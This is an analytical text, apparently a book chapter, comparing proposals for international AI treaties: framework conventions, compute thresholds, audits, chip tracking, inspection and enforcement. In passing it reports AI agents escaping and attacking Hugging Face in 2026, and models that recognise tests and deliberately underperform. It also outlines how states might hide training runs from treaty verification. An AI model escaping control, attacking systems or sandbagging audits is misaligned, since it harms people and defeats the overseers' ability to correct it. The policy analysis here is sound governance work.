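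A framework convention usually has three kinds of clauses, as Villalobos and Maas explain in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024). Some state the treaty's objectives, some commit members to broad duties such as taking "measures" towards those objectives, and some set up a conference of the parties and a secretariat. The broad duties bind members as soon as the convention enters into force, but they are often too vague for anyone to show that a member has broken them. Usually, only members of the convention can join its protocols.

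### The CIGI proposal

In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) start with three problems that they think no government can solve alone. Addressing each problem is an objective of their proposed convention, and each objective has several possible protocols.

| Objective | Possible protocols |
|---|---|
| Share the benefits of AI | Access to safe AI tools and skills; use of AI for global public goods such as vaccines; distribution of the economic gains |
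| Reduce global risks | Public safety; concentration of power over AI; manipulation by highly persuasive AI; military uses |
| Make legitimate decisions | Decisions about future AI that affect everyone; worldwide discussion of AGI and of AI that might be sentient |

The convention would be short. To help states sign quickly, the paper suggests that it set up a conference of the parties and leave most other institutions to the protocols. A state could join the convention and then choose its protocols. This choice would attract members, but poorer states might join a protocol on benefit sharing while the AI powers declined it. Villalobos and Maas warn that a framework loses cohesion if members ratify different protocols.

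The 2024 CIGI proposal argues that governments should negotiate the public safety protocol early, because an AI catastrophe could kill billions of people, might be possible within a few years, and is something every society wants to avoid. Member states would have three main duties. They could not allow any AI system that posed an unacceptable risk within their "sphere of effective control" unless the international community authorised it. They would also have to enforce common standards on their developers and computing providers, and cooperate with verification, including monitoring of their AI facilities.

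The words "effective control" might settle the dispute in the earlier example, where Halvia's leading developer trained a model on rented servers abroad. Both states could be responsible, because the host state controls the servers and Halvia controls the company.

The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Risk to global public safety | Who could develop the system |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone, with no common international rules |
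| Manageable | Developers with a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | Nobody, until safety methods improve |

The protocol would need four bodies besides the laboratory. A council would set the risk levels and decide on sanctions. A scientific commission would estimate how dangerous each type of AI is. An agency would write the licensing standards and monitor states and firms, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

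How much risk to accept is a political question, and the paper suggests looking at other industries for an answer. Nuclear regulators, for example, typically require a plant's chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year. Where scientists disagree about an AI system, the paper recommends using their most cautious estimates. Suppose the council adopted the nuclear figure as its limit for licensing, and estimates of a model's annual risk ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The model would exceed the limit because the council would use the highest estimate, even though the lowest was a tenth of the limit. Its developer would have a reason to pay for research that narrowed the range.

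The nuclear figure would be far too lenient for AI, however. Core damage may kill nobody outside the plant, but if an AI catastrophe killed a billion people, a one-in-10,000 chance each year would mean 100,000 expected deaths a year from a single system.

Nobody can yet reliably determine how much risk an AI system poses. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, Scholefield, Martin and Barten found that most use amounts of training compute instead. Compute limits go out of date, which a limit on risk would not, but inspectors could check compute limits today.

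The paper applies the tiers to two opposite cases. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, nearly all systems would fall into the two lowest tiers. If AI advanced quickly and nobody could reliably control it, even the joint laboratory would not train the most powerful models possible. The escapes of OpenAI's agents in 2026 look more like the second case.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues recognise that states have strong incentives to seek an advantage by breaking or ignoring their commitments, but they leave the question of how to make states join to further research. Their proposal offers a partial answer, since the council could decide on sanctions. In the dangerous case, members would also have to deny computing power to anyone outside the system, which would work as a non-party measure. But the plan to share AI's benefits with all of humanity makes it harder to get states to join,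 because members can't reward them with benefits that every state receives anyway.

### How CIGI hopes to save time

The CIGI proposal argues that diplomacy usually moves too slowly for AI. Under its plan, governments would quickly agree on broad aims and take longer over the more contentious protocols. A core group could adopt the safety protocol before the rest of the world, and members would improve it as they learned more, without waiting for the science to settle. The proposal also recommends drafting a model text now and testing it against difficult scenarios, so that a sudden crisis doesn't push governments into ill-considered rules.

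The main difference from the climate talks is that CIGI wants states to adopt both the convention and its first protocol as soon as possible, rather than several years apart. This could remove most of the delay, but it would also make agreement harder, because governments would have to bargain over licences, inspections and sanctions from the start. A core group that went ahead alone would still face free riders.

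### One framework or several treaties

Villalobos and Maas support a framework mainly because it could stop states from forming rival treaties. They describe how the United States and its allies might conclude a treaty on model safety with limits mild enough to preserve their lead. States that felt excluded might respond with another treaty, perhaps led by China, that demanded strict safety measures and a share of the benefits. The two sets of rules could conflict. A single framework could cover both safety and benefit sharing from the start, which would also let states accept inspections in return for access to AI, for example.

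The 2024 CIGI proposal also argues that a two-stage process suits a technology whose capabilities are hard to predict. Treaties with many members are difficult to amend, so a detailed text written in haste could leave states with bad rules for decades.

The same paper acknowledges that some governments will treat a vague minimum as all they have to do. It cites the international lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states resort to a framework when they are deadlocked, so their negotiations over specific duties will also be long and difficult.

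Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid, with detailed duties where states already agree and vague ones elsewhere. It could ban AI systems likely to escape control, and an international body would start verifying compliance immediately. The convention would list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. It could also make access to members' markets, or to some of the benefits of AI, depend on following the rules. This would give outsiders a reason to join, which CIGI's proposal mostly lacks.

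The CIGI proposal's example of a hybrid is the 1989 Basel Convention, which regulates international shipments of hazardous waste in detail but left liability for damage to a protocol. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, but 25 years later too few had ratified it for it to enter into force. The negotiators were wise to put the shipment rules in the convention itself, where they have applied since 1992.

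A hybrid AI convention depends on duties that states already agree on, and there is little evidence of such agreement. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions calling for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", but every government can accept those words because they forbid nothing. They also see growing support for banning some types or uses of AI, though that support may not last once states have to define what the ban covers.

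### What the Council of Europe treaty requires

The Council of Europe's members negotiated their treaty with 11 observer states, according to Meyer's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024). The observers included Australia, which has not signed. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by the Berlin research institute GPPi, describes how the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks.

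The Council of Europe's treaty (2024) is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Members must take measures to protect courts, elections and public debate, to prevent discrimination and to safeguard personal data. People harmed by an AI system must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision that relied on the system. Members must seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

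Article 16 requires each member to have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to require testing before first use "where appropriate". Members must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but they need not impose one. Many of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can often comply by pointing to laws it already has. Global Partners Digital (2024) criticised the draft because it did not oblige states to align their methods of assessing risk. Two members could therefore both comply and reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

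Members must apply the treaty to AI used by public authorities and by companies acting for them. For other companies, Article 3 lets each member either apply the treaty's principles and duties in full or take "other appropriate measures". A state declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. Tech Policy Press' *Time for an International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that an early round of work recommended covering both public and private actors. American negotiators later pushed for a weaker rule on companies.

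The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl, lists three declarations in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and duties to companies in full, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply them through its 2024 AI Act, which binds companies regardless of the treaty. Ratification therefore required little new of the EU, and Barrett's models predict that states will join under that condition.

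The treaty leaves out much of what people fear most from frontier AI. Members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. The treaty excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

If the treaty had bound the United States in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the government could have responded with whatever measures it considered appropriate, because OpenAI is a private company. The research exclusion might have applied because the agents were being tested, unless the test put someone's rights at risk, for instance by exposing personal data. Article 25 would have imposed the clearest remaining duty, which is to exchange information with other members "as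 appropriate" about significant risks, including those that arise in research.

Members will meet in a conference of the parties, which can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and consider additions to it. Each member must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. No international inspectors check the reports. Members settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. An amendment takes effect only after every member has accepted it. A member can leave at any time with a little over three months' notice.

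A policy brief by GPPi (2026) calls the treaty an important but imperfect move from voluntary principles to "enforceable global standards". The standards could become enforceable within a country, where people would have complaint procedures and an oversight body, but members would have little means of enforcing them against each other.

This matters less than it would in a climate treaty, because many of the harms that the Council of Europe's treaty covers stay within one country. A government that lets its police use biased facial recognition mainly harms its own population, and other states can protect their citizens without its help, so states have little to gain from free riding. For the same reason, the treaty can't show whether states would accept burdensome duties that mostly benefit foreigners.

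### Signatures and legal status

In October 2026, Overheid.nl listed the EU and 20 states as signatories to the Council of Europe treaty. The states include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel, Switzerland and Ukraine, but not China or India. A Council of Europe leaflet counts all G7 members as signatories, though France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, and nobody else has.

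The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Fifteen of the Council of Europe's 19 members outside the EU have signed, and the missing ratifications will probably have to come mostly from that group. The treaty enters into force three to four months after the fifth ratification, so it can't do so before 2027.

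Unlike Kyoto's threshold, the Council of Europe's rule does not depend on size, so ratification by the EU, Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino would be enough to bring the treaty into force. This makes the threshold easy to meet, but a worried government could not infer from the treaty's entry into force that the leading AI powers had joined. Progress since 2024 has been slow, probably more because governments give the treaty low priority than because they oppose it.

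States that took no part in the negotiations, including China, cannot sign the treaty. Once it is in force, they can join only by invitation, which requires the members' unanimous consent. Villalobos and Maas note that India declined to sign the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime partly because it had not helped negotiate it.

The United States signed the treaty under President Biden on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. It has not ratified the treaty or declared how it would apply it to companies. Until a government makes clear that it won't join, its signature obliges it only to refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose. President Trump's administration has not withdrawn the signature, but it has generally been hostile to such agreements. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States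 rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump's January 2026 order to leave the climate convention also withdrew the country from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. American ratification therefore looks unlikely before 2029.

### Does a framework solve free riding or postpone it?

Specific duties can take a long time to follow a framework convention. The Kyoto Protocol's targets, the first binding ones under the climate convention, entered into force nearly 13 years after governments adopted the convention. The last column of the table uses intervals that Villalobos and Maas collected.

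| Framework convention | Later agreement | Between adoption dates | Between entry into force dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 5.6 years | 11 years |
| Climate, 1992 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | 23.6 years | 22 years |
| Biodiversity, 1992 | Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms, 2000 | 7.7 years | 10 years |
| Biodiversity, 1992 | Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources, 2010 | 18.4 years | 21 years |
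| Ozone, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2.5 years | 4 months |

If governments adopted an AI convention at the end of 2027 and then moved at the Kyoto Protocol's pace, specific duties would enter into force in 2040. At the Montreal Protocol's pace, they would enter into force in late 2031. Even Montreal's pace would be slow for AI, because the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete would double at least six times in that period if it kept growing at its recent rate.

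The ozone negotiators were fast partly because they had planned the next step. When they adopted the 1985 convention, they also agreed to keep working on a protocol on CFCs and to aim for 1987, much as Villalobos and Maas recommend for AI. Two months later British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The United States also stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other state cut them. Kyoto's negotiators used the same kind of framework for a problem in which states benefit from free riding, and they took much longer to get a weaker result.

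This comparison suggests that a framework postpones the free-rider problem. It gives states a place to bargain, but it doesn't reduce what they give up through restraint, and a free rider still shares the benefits. Postponement can help if restraint comes to require less sacrifice in the meantime, as cutting emissions did. Restraint on AI is more likely to require greater sacrifice over time, though stronger evidence of danger could still make it more attractive.

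Starting with duties is not clearly faster. Villalobos and Maas observe that treaties on weapons of mass destruction generally contain more specific and robust mechanisms from the outset. A group in Geneva began negotiating a ban on chemical weapons in 1980, governments finished the text in 1992, and it entered into force in 1997. That took 17 years, compared with 14 from the start of the climate negotiations in 1991 to Kyoto's entry into force. But the chemical weapons treaty achieved much more than Kyoto. It came with international inspectors and limits on trade with non-members, and its members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. However, governments had no treaty while they negotiated over chemical weapons, whereas the climate convention gave them regular meetings and emissions reports within a few years.

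Supporters of a framework can reply that institutions built early will be ready when a crisis makes governments willing to act. The International Atomic Energy Agency's earlier guidelines helped governments agree on a convention within months of Chernobyl. Similarly, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked in 1995 for a revision of its rules on epidemics, made little progress until the SARS outbreak of 2003, and finished in 2005. Covid-19 is a less encouraging case. The WHO's members took from the end of 2021 until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they left the rules on sharing pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines to a later annex.

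The reply is most convincing if a crisis changes what governments believe about the danger. In the opening section's two-column table, an accident that raised a government's estimate of the danger from 2% to 20% would make it willing to hold back, if it had some confidence that its rivals would too. Inspectors who already knew where the large data centres were could help provide that confidence within weeks. A crisis would help less if governments drew different lessons from it, or if each decided it needed more powerful AI to defend itself.

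Neither framework would by itself create the technical institutions that are most useful for this purpose. The Council of Europe's treaty provides for meetings and national reports. CIGI's proposed agency could monitor AI facilities, but the safety protocol would create it, not the short convention. If governments adopted only the convention, they could meet after a crisis but would have no inspectors.

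## Treaties with fixed limits on AI training

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons. Each could estimate the size of the other's explosions from the tremors they caused. Two proposals from 2025 would apply a similar approach to AI. All members would accept the same limit on how much computation developers may use to train a model, rather than writing their own pledges, and foreign inspectors would help check compliance. One proposal would stop only models that auditors considered too dangerous, while the other would stop all large training runs, possibly for decades.

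### Pausing the models that fail an audit

After reviewing other treaty proposals, Scholefield and colleagues outlined their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would cover civilian and military models, and they think it could work only if both the United States and China joined. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models in countries such as Britain and Japan, would set a compute threshold and revise it over time.

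A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would face three audits. In one, an institute or another public body would examine the model several times during its development, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private firms could do the other two, which would cover the developer's protection against theft and its handling of risk. The institutes would have to be convinced that the model posed no unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of control. If they were not, member states would have to ensure that its development paused, while work on rival models that had passed could continue.

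The treaty gives no figure for the threshold. The proposals in the review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and most are stricter than the EU's AI Act, which uses 10²⁵. The proposals base the threshold on computation because more of it generally makes models more capable, and because it requires physical chips that a government can count or withhold. But the threshold only selects models for closer examination, and whether to stop one depends on the audits.

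Those audits are the weak point. Britain's institute has stated that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The review also cites an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model which fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless. For example, a model can answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Failing a test also looks less reassuring now that models may recognise tests and deliberately do badly. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. If auditors must prove danger, they will stop few models, but if developers must prove safety, hardly any large model could continue. The treaty leans towards the stricter rule, since the institutes must be convinced that a model is safe.

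The institutes also belong to governments. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% will probably appoint auditors who agree with it, and their approval would let its companies continue. Security rules may keep foreign institutes from examining those companies' models closely, so members would have to trust each other's results. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that inspections by an international body could reduce suspicion, but their provisions don't settle whose judgement would prevail if the American and Chinese institutes disagreed.

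### A ban on large training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would leave auditors much less to decide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Their fifteen-article draft would ban the development of superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the draft limits the computation used in training.

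| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission necessary |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, inspectors' consent |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Ban |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit. Scher and colleagues left a margin in case training methods improved. People could keep using existing models, many of which anyone can download, but could not develop them much further.

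A developer planning a training run in the middle band would have to open its code and data to review. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit other states. A technical body under it would run the system day to day. In an emergency, its director could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This power would avoid the problem that Halvia, the imaginary state in the earlier example, had with a threshold that went out of date between five-yearly reviews.

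### Counting the chips

Inspectors can enforce a limit on computation only if they know where the chips are. The draft covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory might own, so the rule would exempt almost all private computers.

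Each government would first have to find the clusters on its territory, register them and move them to declared sites, starting with the largest. Owners could keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Monitoring begins by | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
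| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Possibly hard |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Hard |

Satellites can spot the largest sites by their heat and by the substations and transmission lines built for them. To find smaller ones, the authorities would have to work through sales records, question the technicians who install cooling systems, offer to buy chips and protect people who report hidden ones. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the sales records and visit places that use suspicious amounts of electricity, including aluminium smelters. The dates in the table come from the draft's appendix. The treaty text gives governments only 120 days to gather every covered cluster, which looks unrealistic by the draft's own estimates.

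Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. China doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state, so Taiwan probably couldn't sign the treaty as one. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest a similar arrangement.

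Once the chips are in declared sites, inspectors have to tell training from inference (running a finished model). With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data centre with slow network cables could answer users' questions but not train a large model. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Military and intelligence sites could have less intrusive checks, but treaty members would then have less assurance about the sites that worried them most.

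Inference is harder to police than training because inspectors would need to know what a model was working on. The draft treats this as manageable because models in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. That judgement is out of date, since developers now give AI a growing share of their research. They could violate the spirit of the ban by using an existing model for this work, without training a new one.

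### What inspectors could miss

A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could detect such a site from outside. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A site that passed the limit would not necessarily have built superintelligence, however. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, would take the same 1,000 chips more than three years. The low limit therefore gives inspectors time to find violators before they get far, provided that training methods stay as they are.

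*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state could hide frontier training on the seabed, and whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal the site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how a developer could instead divide a run among several cloud companies so that each part stayed below the reporting threshold. Training across distant sites is still inefficient, and it is unclear whether it can keep up with the frontier. If it does, large training runs could stop being physically visible within a decade. The same paper cites a sceptic, Mueller, who thinks that controlling AI computation would require controlling all distributed computing, which he calls unrealistic at best.

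More efficient training methods could undermine the treaty even if every developer complied. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without permission. A MIRI analysis published in December 2025 suggests that the computation needed to match existing models might be falling by a factor of 60 each year, in which case the same drop would take less than 14 months.

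The draft treaty restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover research on better general training methods, training across scattered sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would prohibit some of this research and monitor the rest, and members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, could continue.

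A ban on research is much harder to verify than a ban on data centres. Scher and colleagues note that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, so officials could interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Under their draft treaty, members would have to offer asylum to people who exposed violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, some aimed at secret projects and others at known laboratories, declared chips or the spread of technology. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach unnoticed. Research bans probably work best against large companies, which need to recruit, publish and sell, so they would slow progress considerably without stopping it.

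The rules for surprise inspections also have a flaw. A member must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the Executive Council approves by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which this article is modelled on, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. Both superpowers would still have their own intelligence services, and a veto would itself look suspicious, but it would not reveal what was in the building.

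### Rewards for members, denial for outsiders

In *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025), MIRI answers the objection that states would free-ride on a treaty against developing artificial superintelligence (ASI). Members would get access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters, and poorer members would also get technical help and have some of their monitoring paid for by richer ones. Outsiders would get no AI chips or equipment for making them. Members would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services, so that careless foreign firms could not undercut careful domestic ones, and could impose wider sanctions.

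These measures target countries outside the treaty, as the Montreal Protocol's trade bans do. Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, denying chips would work even on a government that thinks the danger is imaginary, because it limits what that government can build. The chips that outside countries already have would also wear out.

Existing chips would last long enough for the order in which countries join to matter. A state with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months. MIRI therefore argues that countries with many chips have to be in the coalition, and expects the United States and China to bring in the others, most of which depend on one or both for trade and technology.

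The reward for joining is less convincing than the penalty. As drafted, the treaty lets outsiders rent computing power in member states, as long as inspectors watch how they use it. A small country with no chip industry could therefore get most of the benefits of membership without accepting any of the duties. The paper acknowledges that members could close this gap by refusing to rent to outsiders.

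The scheme might well get a country such as Brazil or the United Arab Emirates to join, but it can't make the two founders join. Between those two, the draft relies on an assurance game, in which each side is willing to hold back if it is confident that the other is doing the same. Inspections can provide that confidence, but they won't restrain a superpower that considers a catastrophe very unlikely.

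### The use of force

If sanctions fail, Article XII permits "Protective Actions" against any state or group trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it belongs to the treaty. A member could sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Unless time was short, it would first have to try other means. It would also have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

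A single member could decide to attack, and the Executive Council would review the decision afterwards. Since the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block its own condemnation.

One objection is that using force to enforce the treaty could start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that states already attack weapons programmes they fear, as the United States and Israel did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that a written rule would make the threat clearer, and so more likely to deter, and would set limits that don't exist now. They consider force a last resort, but think the treaty would fail without it.

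Their precedents involve states that had no nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 and faced sanctions, but no country bombed it. A strike on a data centre in Russia would differ from those precedents because Russia has nuclear weapons, and Russia would not be bound by a promise among the treaty's members. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and many international lawyers reject extending that right to dangers that have not yet materialised.

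Attackers could also act on wrong information, as the United States and Britain did when they invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. From above, a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one answering customers' questions. Inspections would reduce the risk of error among members, but attackers would have to judge outsiders mostly from intelligence reports.

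### How such a treaty would end

A government that wants a ban now may be unsure about it in ten years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines what should happen when members want to relax the limits or leave. None of the eight earlier agreements in the study, which include Paris and the main nuclear treaties, specifies what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose. They mostly cover states that want to leave before that point.

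| | MIRI's draft | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Who sets the conditions for relaxing limits | Executive Council | A new organisation proposes them, and members must agree |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months |
| Cost of leaving | Loss of large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, with force still possible afterwards | Mainly reputation |

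Finke argues that states are more willing to join a treaty if they can withdraw from it, especially where their view of the risks may change quickly. A treaty that leaves them too little freedom is also more likely to drive them to cheat. The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If an outsider suddenly obtained enough chips to catch up, members could withdraw before it finished building a data centre to use them. With a notice period of a year, they would still be bound by the treaty when the outsider overtook them.

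But an exit option that reassures one member also alarms the others. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so a rival that could leave in four months and start training at once would be a serious threat. MIRI's terms address this by requiring a state to hand over or disable its large clusters before it leaves, which makes leaving nearly pointless. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. A government that trusted the treaty might accept such terms, but they would give governments that doubted it good reason not to sign, and the treaty needs those governments too.

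Finke recommends an exit clause only because some outsider might be able to build frontier AI. If no outsider could, Finke would leave the clause out, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and let nobody leave for about 14 years, was relatively successful. That treaty ended after Japan gave notice. If MIRI's plan to keep chips from outsiders worked, it would remove the main reason for an easy exit.

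It is also hard to decide when the limits should rise. With a fixed end date, developers could spend the last year preparing to race. If the test were a period without serious AI incidents, somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. A panel of experts might judge the science better, but governments would resist leaving the decision to it. Finke would therefore start with the limits and give members five years to agree on conditions for relaxing them. If they can't agree, they may extend the treaty by two years or end it. A government that wants to race could therefore escape the limits simply by refusing to agree until the time runs out.

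Scher and colleagues would want several years of success in making AI systems reliably do what people intend, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse before a pause ends. They think this could take decades. They also think a shorter pause might help a good deal, but that governments should prepare for a long one because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

### Would the superpowers agree?

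The draft acknowledges that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to accept it. The United States would give up its lead, China would give up the chance to overtake it, and each would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* judged that even a less drastic proposal, CHARTS, would be unworkable until the political elite in at least one of the two countries became much more concerned about extreme risks.

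The United States' 1946 offer to put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up its own bombs is a discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to accept inspections and forgo its own bomb while the United States still had some. An AI treaty would not have quite this problem, since nobody has superintelligence yet. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, prefers to compare it to a defensive alliance, and gives examples of rivals and even enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. But countries would first have to agree that the threat from AI exists, while the partners in most of those alliances could already see their enemy.

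MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole draft treaty at once. The United States and China might begin by promising not to attack power grids and hospitals with AI, then set up direct lines between officials, exchange information about their most capable systems and warn each other of large training runs. They could test inspection methods together before negotiating limits. These steps are plausible because they involve little sacrifice and would be useful even without a ban. But they take time, and MIRI warns that every year of delay makes the ban harder to enforce, because chips spread and training gets cheaper. Some people would rather begin a ban without the United States and China.

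### Who would hold the power, and what people would lose

Other governments might object even if the United States and China agreed. Under the draft, an amendment takes effect once the Executive Council adopts it, so the two countries could change every other member's obligations. Either could also stop a French or Indian company's medium-sized training run, perhaps to protect its own firms. Scher and colleagues reply that the two countries dominate AI anyway, and that a small council can react faster. Both points are true, but they would do little to reassure a country that would have inspectors on its soil and no vote. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote shows that a treaty can tighten its limits quickly without giving two members control.

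The treaty would also give governments more power over their own citizens, since officials would have to register chips and track researchers. The authors accept that an authoritarian government could abuse this, and suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. They mainly reply that the race is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close, but weaker if it is decades away, because people would then live under surveillance for decades before the danger was near.

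The same uncertainty applies to the benefits that would be lost. Patients would still get new diagnostic tools, and companies could keep using the models they have, but nobody could train a much better general model. The loss would grow every year, and so would the temptation to leave the treaty. Some critics would rather work on defences, such as repairing software before attackers exploit it. Scher and colleagues answer that defenders may be too slow, and that for some weapons, perhaps including engineered diseases, there may be no affordable defence. They also argue that no other industry would be allowed to impose a 10% chance of human extinction, and that regulators set strict rules for risks hundreds of times smaller. A government that accepts the 10% estimate has little reason to object to losing these benefits. One that puts the risk at 0.1% might still agree to the audits in the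 Conditional AI Safety Treaty, since it would lose far fewer benefits if its models passed.

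## A coalition of middle powers without the United States and China

A ban on superintelligence could also begin among countries that have no prospect of building it. In 2025 Alex Amadori, Eva B. and co-authors proposed that middle powers bind themselves to prevent superintelligence, then press the United States and China until both joined. A middle power is a state with diplomatic and economic weight that is not a superpower, which in AI means any such state other than those two. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the two superpowers would instead found the agreement and then bring in everyone else.

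If a treaty starts with middle powers, the free-rider problem shifts from restraint to enforcement. Canada or Brazil would give up very little by promising not to build superintelligence. They would give up much more by punishing a superpower that tried to build it, and every middle power would benefit from the punishment whether or not it helped.

### The Vassal's Wager

The case for the coalition rests on a forecast in a companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). Once AI systems do most AI research, the country with the best system also improves it fastest, so its lead can only grow. The paper predicts that unless governments agree to stop, the superpowers will race for an advantage that no rival could overcome. One of them might then dominate the world permanently, or people might lose control of the AI. A superpower that thought it was losing might also start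 a major war before it was too late.

A middle power can neither win this race nor stop it alone. It can ally itself with one superpower and hope that its patron wins, which the paper calls the Vassal's Wager. The bet pays off only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a war and then respects the sovereignty of an ally it no longer needs. If the patron has an even chance of winning and each of the other three conditions has an 80% chance of being met, the ally comes out well about 26% of the time. Britain and France could in theory threaten to use their nuclear weapons against dangerous AI projects, but the paper considers such a threat very shaky, because the red line would be vague and the threat could not be carried out in small steps.

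If AI progress levels off, or if several countries stay close in AI capability, the wager looks more like an ordinary alliance. The paper examines that case only briefly, but still predicts trouble for middle powers, because companies based in the superpowers could automate much of the middle powers' economies and weaken their bargaining position.

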